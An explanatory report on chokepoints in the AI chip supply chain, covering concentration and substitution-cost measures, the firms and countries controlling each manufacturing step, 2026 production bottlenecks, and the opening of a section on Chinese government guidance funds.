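# Chokepoints in U.S. technology supply chains and Chinese state-guided capital

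## What makes a technology a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control, that buyers cannot quickly replace, and whose loss would stop or badly damage whatever depends on it. The word comes from geography, where it means a narrow passage such as the Strait of Hormuz. In technology it usually refers to a machine, material or software that only a handful of companies can make well. The supply chain for artificial intelligence hardware has several chokepoints, and the United States and China have each learned to cut the other off from the ones they control.

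The Chinese term for a chokepoint is 卡脖子 (qia bozi), or "stranglehold", which refers to a technology that China must import and that foreign governments could cut off. The idea took hold after the U.S. government cut off ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, both Chinese technology companies, from American suppliers. Chinese state media went on to publish a list of 35 such technologies, according to the industrial-policy newsletter a/symmetric. The Chinese government tries to remove these chokepoints largely with state-guided capital, meaning equity or credit from government bodies, state banks or funds they sponsor, directed at least partly by policy goals. Some of this money funds Chinese substitutes, and some has gone into foreign firms that own the missing technology. The United States screens foreign investment and restricts exports, but it also depends on China for materials such as refined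 rare earths.

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an AI chip by arranging billions of transistors (tiny switches) with electronic design automation (EDA), software for designing and checking chips. The design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, of which Taiwan's TSMC is the largest. The foundry builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines deposit a film of material, lithography prints a pattern on it with light, and etching removes the material the pattern leaves exposed. Most layers need deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Fabrication takes hundreds of steps over several months, and an advanced plant costs more than $10 billion, according to Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor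 Supply Chains*. After cutting the wafer into chips, the manufacturer places the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data, and connects them closely enough to work as one unit. This stage is called advanced packaging. Assemblers then mount these units on circuit boards with power, cooling and network connections to make servers, the computers that fill data centres.

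### From dependence to chokepoint

Every importer depends on its suppliers, but usually without much danger. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that most threats to withhold goods are weak because the country making the threat controls too little of the supply or its target can find good substitutes. Four tests identify the dangerous dependencies: how concentrated the suppliers are, whether substitutes exist, how long it would take to build a replacement, and how much damage a cut-off would do. To exploit such a dependency, a government also needs the legal and practical means to enforce a cut-off.

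Analysts use different criteria to identify chokepoints. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) requires that one country or a close coalition hold a dominant share, that there be no short-term substitutes, and that the country or coalition be able to hurt the target far more than itself. In *Technological Chokepoints*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) measure a country's exposure by concentration, substitutability, switching costs and time to replace, and score the technology's importance separately. Separate scores are sensible because a country can be badly exposed to a supplier of something it could live without. Sim and colleagues recommend restraint in such cases.

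Fishman's threshold for concentration is close to monopoly. The United States buys only about 13 percent of the world's imports, so an exporter shut out of the American market can still sell to nearly nine-tenths of the world economy. Nvidia, by contrast, has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. The result also depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) describe how the United States designated its entire machine-tool industry as strategic in 1986 and negotiated five-year limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard models that no single country dominated. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were already weakening Japan's position in some types, and the limits kept those suppliers from expanding. Japan's real strength was in narrow product lines such as grinders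 for ceramics.

Almost anything has a substitute eventually, so whether a technology is a chokepoint depends on the period considered. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China curbed exports, American shelves emptied. Fishman calls masks a false chokepoint because American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, but a hospital in March 2020 might have considered them a real one. It is useful to compare how long a replacement takes with how long existing stocks last.

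A sole domestic supplier can be a chokepoint even when no foreign adversary is involved, as a case described by Ding and Dafoe shows. In 1988 the American company Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Qualifying another source would have taken longer than the remaining fibre would have lasted. Officials and aerospace firms negotiated a deal to keep the plant open. How much protection stocks provide also depends on the good. A chip factory uses chemicals continuously, so a cut-off disrupts it as soon as its stock runs down, but its installed machines keep working as long as parts and service are available.

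The damage test covers losses to both the buyer and the supplier. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect them, but American tariffs on Canada also raise costs for American refineries, car makers and households. According to Fishman, the effective tariff rate on Canadian goods was only 3.1 percent by December 2025 because Washington had exempted most of them. A threat is less credible when it would also hurt the side making it, but the target is just as exposed if the threat is carried out.

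### Who can enforce a cut-off?

The fifth test comes from political science. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global commerce tends to run through a few hubs rather than spreading power evenly, as many liberal theorists had expected. Hubs form because newcomers to a network connect to members that already have many connections, services such as payment systems become more valuable as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn faster than firms at the edge. Businesses built these hubs to save money, and governments with authority over them then found that they could use the hubs for coercion.

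Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a network hub. It can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others the use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give its operator orders. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the United States and its European allies together could obtain its data and exclude a country's banks. On the internet, the United States had the hubs and the power to collect information from them, but it had no domestic institutions for forcing other states off the network, so it could not use the internet as a chokepoint despite having comparable economic weight in both cases.

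Farrell and Newman developed their argument on finance and the internet, and offered supply chains only as an anecdotal parallel. Their point that governments have to act together when hubs lie in several jurisdictions applies well to chip-making, where the hubs are spread this way. Restrictions on goods are harder to enforce, however. A payment network can refuse a message immediately, but a chip sold lawfully in one country can be resold in another, so a government restricting goods must also trace who ends up with them. Control of chokepoints also does not stay with one country permanently. In a later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman write that the United States now has to defend itself against powers with chokepoints of their own.

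### Measuring concentration and the cost of a cut-off

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000, two equal suppliers score 5,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. The index is best known from competition policy, but Albert Hirschman devised it in 1945 to study how concentrated a country's trade was among its partners and how that concentration gave large states power over small ones.

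Analysts still use it that way. Caixin's *China's U.S. Import Dependence Is Narrowing Unevenly* (2026) treats a score of 3,000 or more as a sign of high dependence, and finds that 48.3 percent of the broad product chapters in China's 2025 imports reach it. A threshold that nearly half of all chapters reach is poorly suited to identifying chokepoints. The index doesn't measure substitutes, rebuilding time or damage, and it leaves out politics. Three equal suppliers in three countries score 3,333, but if those countries are allies and act together, the buyer in effect faces a monopoly.

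A better gauge is the rise in cost when particular suppliers withdraw. Suppose a buyer combines several suppliers' versions of an input, and let s be the elasticity of substitution between them. If one version becomes 1 percent dearer relative to another, the buyer's purchases of it fall by about s percent relative to the other. A high s means that the versions are nearly interchangeable. When s is constant and above 1, the cost of one unit of the combined input is

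P = (b₁p₁^(1−s) + b₂p₂^(1−s) + …)^(1/(1−s)),

where each p is a supplier's price and each b reflects how useful its version is. A supplier's share of spending equals its own term divided by the whole sum in the brackets. If suppliers with a combined share w withdraw, and the others keep their prices unchanged, the sum shrinks to a fraction 1 − w of what it was. The cost of the input therefore rises by the factor

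(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1)).

With s = 3, the exponent is −1/2. Losing half of supply therefore multiplies the cost by the square root of 2, a 41 percent rise, and losing 90 percent multiplies it by the square root of 10, a 216 percent rise. The table adds other shares and elasticities. The elasticity of 6 comes from *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), which uses it for goods and uses 1.78 for financial services.

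| Share of supply withdrawn | Cost increase, s = 6 | Cost increase, s = 3 | Cost increase, s = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 41% | 143% |
| 85% | 46% | 158% | about 1,040% |
| 90% | 58% | 216% | about 1,810% |
| 95% | 82% | 347% | about 4,560% |

The formula gives different results for markets with nearly the same index score. A market with two equal suppliers scores 5,000. A market in which one firm has 70 percent, a second has 10 percent and twenty more have 1 percent each scores 5,020. With s = 3, losing the largest supplier raises the buyer's cost by 41 percent in the first market and by 83 percent in the second.

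I would not read the table as a forecast for chips, and neither should anyone planning for a sudden embargo.

The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet any extra demand at their old prices. A new chip plant takes years to build, so the true cost would be higher in the first months. Clayton and colleagues say their own calculation describes the medium run, after buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases. The formula also covers only the choice among suppliers of the same input, and extra memory cannot make up for missing lithography, however cheap the memory is.

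### Why near-total control matters so much

The same expression explains Clayton and colleagues' central result. They model a dominant country, a "hegemon", that threatens to withhold inputs unless foreign firms or governments do something they otherwise wouldn't, such as paying more, restricting their trade with a third country or making a political concession. The target can comply and keep access to every input, or refuse and make do without those the hegemon controls. It will accept any demand that hurts it less than losing access would, so the most the hegemon can extract is the difference between how well off the target is with those inputs and without them. The hegemon can extract more by threatening to withhold several inputs at once.

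Power in this sense grows slowly at first and then very fast as the hegemon's share of supply rises, because the cost to the target depends on what remains after a cut-off. When the hegemon's share rises from 5 to 15 percent, the remainder falls only from 95 percent to 85. When the share rises from 85 to 95 percent, the remainder falls by two-thirds, from 15 percent to 5. With s = 3, the first increase raises the cost of a cut-off from about 3 percent to 8 percent, and the second raises it from 158 to 347 percent. Low substitutability compounds the effect, and as s approaches 1, even a supplier with a small share becomes indispensable.

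Clayton and colleagues' full measure of power combines concentration among foreign suppliers with how much the target spends on the input, how much of the input comes from abroad, and how easily domestic producers can fill the gap. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) construct a related measure by averaging a country's import dependence across sectors, giving more weight to those with low trade elasticities. They also allow the target to retaliate. Applying their measure to 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues find that almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing, while finance is an important source of America's. They note that such broad sectors can hide narrow inputs, including rare earths and other minerals used in semiconductors. Their estimates therefore support the general mechanism better than they support any claim about a particular chip tool.

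A small or medium-sized country can gain a good deal of security from a little diversification in the right place, because a rival supplier with a tenth of the market can remove much of a hegemon's power over it. Clayton and colleagues argue that the financial sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect on Russia partly because it had developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014. The calculation does not fit China's position in chips, because it treats the target as too small to move world prices. A buyer of China's size could not meet its demand from a supplier with a tenth of the market unless that supplier greatly expanded its capacity.

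Shared systems are efficient partly because so many countries use them, so each country that leaves to protect itself makes them less valuable to the rest. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries acting separately will insulate themselves too much, and that a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its own coercion, since other countries then have less reason to leave.

### Chokepoints and strategic assets

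Ding and Dafoe propose judging how strategic a technology is by multiplying three factors: importance, externality and nationalization. This standard is stricter than that of governments, which often call a technology "strategic" when they mean only that it is advanced or has military uses. Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit to others that the firm making the decision does not take into account. Nationalization, in their unusual sense, is the degree to which the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals. Because the factors are multiplied, a technology that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are very important to an infantry platoon, but they are not strategic because most countries can easily make or buy them.

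The externality explains why a government might need to act. A manufacturer that buys from the cheapest foreign source keeps the savings, while the whole country bears the risk that the source will be cut off. Ding and Dafoe call this the dependency logic, and of their logics it is the one that corresponds to a chokepoint. Their historical example is nitrate, an ingredient of explosives. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British blockade cut Germany off from it in the First World War. Synthetic nitrogen may have saved Germany from a much earlier defeat.

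A technology can also be strategic without being a chokepoint. Under the cumulative logic, experience and scale keep competitors out, as with aircraft engines. Under the infrastructure logic, a technology raises productivity well beyond the firms that make it, as railways did. Chips have fit both logics and have also been a chokepoint. Restricting chip exports exploits a rival's dependence, but it can also take away sales that help domestic producers stay ahead. The framework does not resolve that trade-off, and Ding and Dafoe present it as a diagnostic aid, not as a tested theory of which policies succeed.

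### The ballpoint-pen project

China's attempt to make its own steel for ballpoint pens shows how people can misidentify a chokepoint. Caixin's *China Steelmaker Finally Puts the Ball in Ballpoint Pen* (2017) reported that by 2017 China made around 38 billion pens a year, more than any other country, but imported over 1,000 tons of special steel for their tips, largely from Japan and Switzerland. The difficult part was the socket, a steel holder for the ball no more than 0.23 centimetres across. China Daily reported that China already made and exported the tungsten carbide balls, though some later accounts, including a/symmetric's, describe the ball as the missing part.

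China's science ministry launched a research project on pen-tip steel in 2011, and the state-owned steelmaker TISCO spent five years and 60 million yuan of public money on it. In January 2017 TISCO said it could mass-produce the steel and would replace imports within two years, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn (2017). The company's shares rose by nearly 30 percent. Yet China reportedly remained 80 percent dependent on imported tips, according to a/symmetric. Pen makers were reluctant to switch because the new steel worked poorly with their Swiss machine tools and with Japanese and German ink. Steel mills had little reason to run a separate production line for such small quantities.

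Pen steel meets the first three tests reasonably well. Few countries supplied it, substitutes were poor, and a domestic version took five years to develop. But it fails the damage test, because the imports cost only 120 million yuan a year (about $17.3 million, or less than a twentieth of a cent per pen) and a shortage of pens would not have stopped anything else important. Still, the project cost only half of one year's import bill, and would have been a bargain if the pen makers had adopted the steel.

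Their refusal points to a second mistake, which matters more for chips. The project treated the factories as dependent on a single material, when they relied on steel, machines and ink that already worked together. Lin Xueping, a Chinese industry analyst quoted by the newsletter a/symmetric, calls the products on chokepoint lists "just the tip of the iceberg". The newsletter's *Why China still can't make ballpoint pens* suggests that China's advanced machine tools may face similar problems, which top-down industrial policy would struggle to solve.

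## Which steps in making AI hardware are bottlenecks, and who controls them?

A cut-off at almost any step in making AI chips would do serious damage, because a chip that misses one step is worthless. The steps differ in how many firms can perform them, how long a newcomer would need to learn them, and how often they become bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the step that limits how many chips the industry can make at a given time, and it need not be a chokepoint. Design software is rarely in short supply, since a vendor can issue another licence at almost no cost, yet a government with authority over the vendors can stop a rival's engineers from designing advanced chips. Packaging has limited AI chip production for long periods, but its suppliers have multiplied their capacity within a few years.

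Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing processes in nanometres (nm), such as 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits, though it no longer measures any part of the chip. Most AI processors sold in 2025 used the 5 nm family of processes, and the newest designs use 3 nm.

### Design software

An engineer first uses a specialised programming language to describe what a chip should do. EDA software turns the description into billions of transistors, arranges them on the chip and routes the wires between them. It then checks that every signal arrives on time and that the foundry can manufacture the result. The last check relies on a process design kit, a set of files from the foundry that specify what its machines can print. Before customers can use a new process, EDA vendors work with foundries for years to tune their tools to it.

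Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, each have about 30 percent of the world market for chip design software. Siemens EDA, which is based in Oregon and German-owned, has about 13 percent. American export law reaches all three firms, so a foreign chip designer faces something close to a single supplier. The smaller vendors mostly sell tools for particular tasks and cannot replace the full set. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration score is little more than 2,000, well below the 3,000 that Caixin treats as high dependence, but the score counts the three firms as separate suppliers.

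A rival EDA company would need dozens of programs that work together, and a foundry willing to share details of an unreleased process. Chip designers also have good reason to avoid unproven tools, because if an error reaches the factory, they must pay for new masks, the templates that carry the circuit pattern, and wait months for corrected chips. A set of masks for an advanced chip can cost tens of millions of dollars. Empyrean, China's leading EDA company, acknowledged in a prospectus that it could not yet cover the full digital design process alone, according to *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, a 2024 report from the American think tank ITIF. Replacing the tools for the newest processes would probably take around a decade. A cut-off would do damage gradually, as licences expired and foundries introduced processes that the old software did not support.

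### Lithography

ASML, a Dutch company, makes every EUV machine that chip factories use. It also makes more than 90 percent of immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, and Nikon of Japan makes the rest.

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive film, and shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size. The narrowest line it can print in a dense pattern is about

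d = kλ/NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) reflects how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k at its minimum, d is 36 nm, and working machines manage about 38 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm. The standard EUV machine has an NA of just 0.33, but it still prints lines of about 13 nm.

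No ordinary lamp or laser emits useful amounts of light at that wavelength. In ASML's machine, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber, and a laser hits each droplet at least twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet. A much stronger pulse then turns it into a plasma that is many times hotter than the surface of the sun and emits EUV light. Hydrogen flows through the chamber to carry off tin that would otherwise coat the mirror collecting the light. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, develops the source, and the German firm Trumpf builds the laser.

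Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the mask is a mirror. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors from dozens of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light. The light reflects roughly eleven times between the source and the wafer, which leaves about 2 percent of it (0.7¹¹), so the source has to be extremely powerful to compensate.

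During an exposure, the wafer and the mask move in opposite directions on separate stages. The mask moves four times as fast because the optics shrink its image by a factor of four. The stages must stay synchronised while accelerating rapidly, and each new layer must line up with the one beneath it to within about a nanometre. ASML's factory in Wilton, Connecticut, builds the modules that hold and move the mask.

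American national laboratories and a consortium led by Intel did much of the early research on EUV in the 1990s, and ASML joined them in 1999. ASML delivered prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began volume production with EUV only in 2018 and 2019. ITIF puts ASML's investment at €6 billion over 17 years. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for the work. Nikon and Canon, which had once led the lithography market, also worked on EUV but gave up. A newcomer today would know that the method works and could hire people who had built parts of it, but it would still have to make the light source, mirrors and stages work together, and a weakness in any of them ruins the machine. A programme starting from nothing would probably take more than ten years.

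The Dutch government licenses exports of the finished machine, but Washington also has leverage because ASML cannot build one without the parts from San Diego and Connecticut. Germany could in principle use Zeiss and Trumpf in the same way. But no American company makes an advanced lithography machine, so Intel depends on ASML as much as TSMC does.

ASML (2026) estimated that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise both figures by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 and 170, and was considering a similar increase for 2028. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that by October the company expected demand to exceed even its planned capacity in both years.

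ASML also sells a newer "High-NA" EUV machine, which raises NA to 0.55 and prints lines of about 8 nm. It is not yet indispensable. Intel uses it for some layers of one processor family, but ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) describes those layers as "dual-qualified", meaning Intel can also print them on the standard machine. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that TSMC plans to adopt High-NA only in 2030.

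### Finer patterns without EUV

A factory without EUV can use DUV machines to print patterns finer than a single exposure allows. The simplest method splits a dense pattern between two masks and prints the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. Another method starts with lines 80 nm apart, measured from centre to centre, and coats them with a thin film. Etching removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line. The factory then dissolves the original lines, leaving thin walls of film 40 nm apart. Repeating the procedure halves the spacing to 20 nm. The factory needs further exposures to cut these long parallel walls into the shapes of a circuit.

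Every extra pass takes time and adds a risk that a defect or misalignment will ruin the chip. To use invented numbers, suppose a manufacturer replaces EUV on 20 layers, each layer needs three extra passes, and 99.5 percent of chips survive each pass. Only 0.995⁶⁰, or 74 percent, survive all 60 extra passes. If each pass takes a day, production also takes two months longer. Intel's 10 nm process was delayed by several years, and the company blamed repeated patterning for part of the delay.

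TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV alone in 2018, and China's SMIC has since made chips of a similar generation. DUV can therefore partly substitute for EUV. It has no substitute itself, and even the most advanced chips use it for most of their layers, while older chips use no EUV at all. Losing access to immersion DUV machines, or to the parts and service that keep them running, would do more damage than losing EUV.

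### Deposition, etching and inspection

The most precise deposition machines feed two gases into a chamber in turn, so each cycle adds roughly one layer of atoms. Etching machines use plasma, an electrically charged gas, and often cut holes dozens of times deeper than they are wide. Inspection machines find defects and check whether the layers line up, so engineers can correct a fault before it spoils weeks of production.

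Three Californian companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are among the largest suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Lam has a little under half of the market for etching machines, Tokyo Electron of Japan has about a quarter, and Applied has most of the rest. KLA has more than half of the market for inspection and measurement machines. In deposition, Applied has about 85 percent of the market for one method, sputtering, and the Dutch company ASM International has about half of the market for another, atomic layer deposition. Tokyo Electron also makes about 90 percent of the machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it after exposure. These machines work alongside ASML's scanners, so Japan and the Netherlands each have a chokepoint at this step.

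The United States is less dominant in etching when it acts alone. Lam and Applied together have roughly 65 percent of the market for etching machines. If the elasticity of substitution between suppliers' machines is s = 3, losing the American ones would raise the cost of etching by 69 percent. If Japan's Tokyo Electron also withdrew, buyers would lose about 90 percent of the supply, and the cost would rise by 216 percent. The elasticity is an assumption, but the comparison shows why American officials have worked so hard to persuade Japan to adopt similar controls.

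A competitor has to match both the machine and its recipe, the temperatures, gases and timing used in each step. Chipmakers and equipment makers work these out together, and a change in one step can disrupt the next. Testing a replacement machine in production can take a year or more, and a chipmaker has little reason to start while its existing supplier performs well. A new supplier might need only a few years for older processes, as Chinese firms have found in etching and deposition. Inspection equipment is harder to replace because KLA has decades of data on what harmful defects look like.

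### Leading-edge manufacturing

TSMC controls about 90 percent of the world's advanced-node fabrication, according to Epoch AI, an AI research group. Samsung and Intel have bought the same machines from ASML, Applied and Lam for years. TSMC's advantage is mainly its engineers' knowledge of how to use them. A manufacturer with more customers finds and fixes more faults in its process. Samsung began 3 nm production in 2022, several months before TSMC, but poor yields (the share of chips that work) kept most large customers away.

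A new process takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that choosing a manufacturing partner is not like an everyday purchase. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from considering other manufacturers, but the difficulties at Samsung and Intel support his point. A designer that switches foundries has to adapt the chip to the new foundry's rules, make test chips and wait for capacity. Even Terafab, a chip-making project that Tesla and SpaceX launched, has discussed a partnership with TSMC, which insists on operating any shared plant itself.

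Most of TSMC's advanced capacity is in Taiwan, where it plans another 13 leading-edge and packaging plants over the next several years. It has committed $265 billion to Arizona, where its second plant should begin 3 nm production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张. The Arizona plants reduce American dependence on Taiwan but don't end it. Taiwan's government has little reason to embargo exports to the United States, its main protector, but an earthquake, blockade or war could stop them.

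### High-bandwidth memory

AI processors can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the gap because thousands of short wires connect it to the processor. To make HBM, the manufacturer thins chips of DRAM (ordinary working memory), etches thousands of vertical holes through each, fills the holes with metal and stacks eight to sixteen chips on a base chip. One bad joint can spoil the whole stack. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as standard DRAM, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

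Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes for advanced AI chips. In late 2025 SK Hynix had a little under 60 percent of the market, and Samsung and Micron had about a fifth each. Samsung is one of the world's largest memory makers, but its 12-layer version of HBM3E, the generation then in widest use, reportedly needed about a year and a half to pass Nvidia's tests. A company without Samsung's experience would take much longer.

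Micron gives the United States some protection, although it has made most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. The Korean firms depend on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment, and SK Hynix also relies on TSMC to make the base chip for HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

### Advanced packaging and substrates

The leading packaging method is TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). It places the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with far denser wiring than a circuit board can hold. High yields are important because a failed package wastes a good processor and several expensive stacks of memory. TSMC's yields exceed 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

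TSMC packages most leading AI chips, but other companies can learn packaging faster than they can learn to make processors. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Orders TSMC cannot fill have gone to SPIL in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States, and Intel's EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer, according to TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026). Customers have to redesign their packages to switch. But a replacement probably takes two or three years, so packaging is a weaker chokepoint than the processor. Its location is still a problem for the United States. When TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, the chips had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

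The interposer sits on a substrate, a small layered board that carries power and signals between the package and the server's circuit board. Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are among the main substrate makers. Nearly all substrate makers insulate the layers with a film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for the flavouring MSG. Ajinomoto has more than 95 percent of the market for this film. Few competitors enter because the film is cheap and the market is small, as with pen steel, but the film holds up production of something much more valuable. A chip designer would save almost nothing by using a cheaper substitute, and could lose a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars if it failed.

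### What limited AI chip output in 2026?

A processor needs logic, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, so output is the smallest of three numbers:

chips = min(L, M, P),

where L, M and P are the numbers of chips for which the industry has enough logic wafers, memory and packaging. Suppose that it has logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 9.5 million and memory for 9 million. It can make 9 million. If memory supply rises by 10 percent, output rises by less than 6 percent, because packaging then becomes the limit.

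Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) after that. It expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Its argument rests partly on purchases in 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. The high shares don't by themselves show a shortage, because HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, and AI chip designers would buy nearly all of both even if there were plenty. The low share for logic is more informative, since it means that AI firms could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

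Better evidence of a memory shortage is that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. But Epoch AI's data end in 2025, so its view of 2026 is partly a forecast.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives more weight to 3 nm wafers as a bottleneck. The Decoder reports that the firm estimates AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60 percent in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Redirecting a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for smartphones would provide enough logic chips for about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin processors. AI companies therefore still had some room to outbid other buyers in 2026, but they will have much less in 2027.

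The evidence conflicts on how tight packaging capacity is. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026) concludes that the main constraint had moved to HBM. It cites TrendForce figures that TSMC's packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20 percent of demand early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year. Yet in July Wei described packaging as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Wei also welcomed Intel's competing method because more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers, which implies that some customers could get more wafers than they could package. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that all three were still in short supply.

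High-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to have been the tightest limit over 2026 as a whole, though not by a wide margin, and the tightest limit differed between companies. For example, Broadcom, which designs AI chips for other firms, wanted more TSMC wafers in December and also faced limits on optical components, circuit boards and packaging, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. Much of the evidence comes from suppliers with a commercial interest or from analysts whose models outsiders cannot check.

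The shortage was also spreading to equipment. In July TSMC expected no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October it said tool supply was tight and expected chip supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, a Korean news report. TSMC's comments and ASML's warning suggest that lithography could soon be a bottleneck as well as a chokepoint.

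A general shortage makes threats to withhold supply more credible. A buyer that loses its supplier cannot find spare capacity elsewhere, and the supplier loses little by refusing one customer when others are waiting. Export controls therefore cost the seller much less when a product is sold out than when demand is weak.

### Where the United States depends on others

American companies lead in chip design, electronic design automation (EDA) software and inspection, and share the lead in etching and deposition. ASML's American operations also supply essential parts of its lithography machines. With cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands, the United States can keep almost any country from equipping a new leading-edge factory. But it cannot supply its own AI industry alone. Its share of world chip production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021, according to ITIF. It relies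 on the Netherlands for lithography, South Korea for most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Japan for substrate film and resist machines, and Taiwan for most advanced manufacturing and packaging.

None of these governments is likely to cut the United States off, and each would suffer badly if it did. They could more realistically refuse to join American restrictions on China, or ask for something in return for joining. The table gives approximate shares for 2024 to 2026. The last column lists the governments with direct authority over the suppliers first, then the United States where it could act through American parts or equipment.

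| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate share | Governments able to cut supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 75% together | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands; United States through parts |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | ASML over 90% | Netherlands, Japan; United States through parts |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | 90% together | United States, Japan |
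| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Applied 85% of sputtering; ASM International about half of atomic-layer machines | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | 90% | Japan |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | Over 50% | United States |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan; United States through equipment |
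| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% together; Korean firms about 80% | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC | Large majority | Taiwan; United States through equipment |
| Substrate film | Ajinomoto | Over 95% | Japan |

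## How does Chinese state-guided capital work?

A company trying to build a Chinese lithography machine or a full set of chip-design tools may go ten years without a competitive product. Banks hesitate to lend to it because it has few assets to pledge, and most private investors want their money back sooner. Local governments used to help such companies mainly with subsidies. Since 2014 they have relied more on government guidance funds. These are investment funds that a government sponsors and partly finances, hoping to attract other money, serve industrial policy and earn a return.

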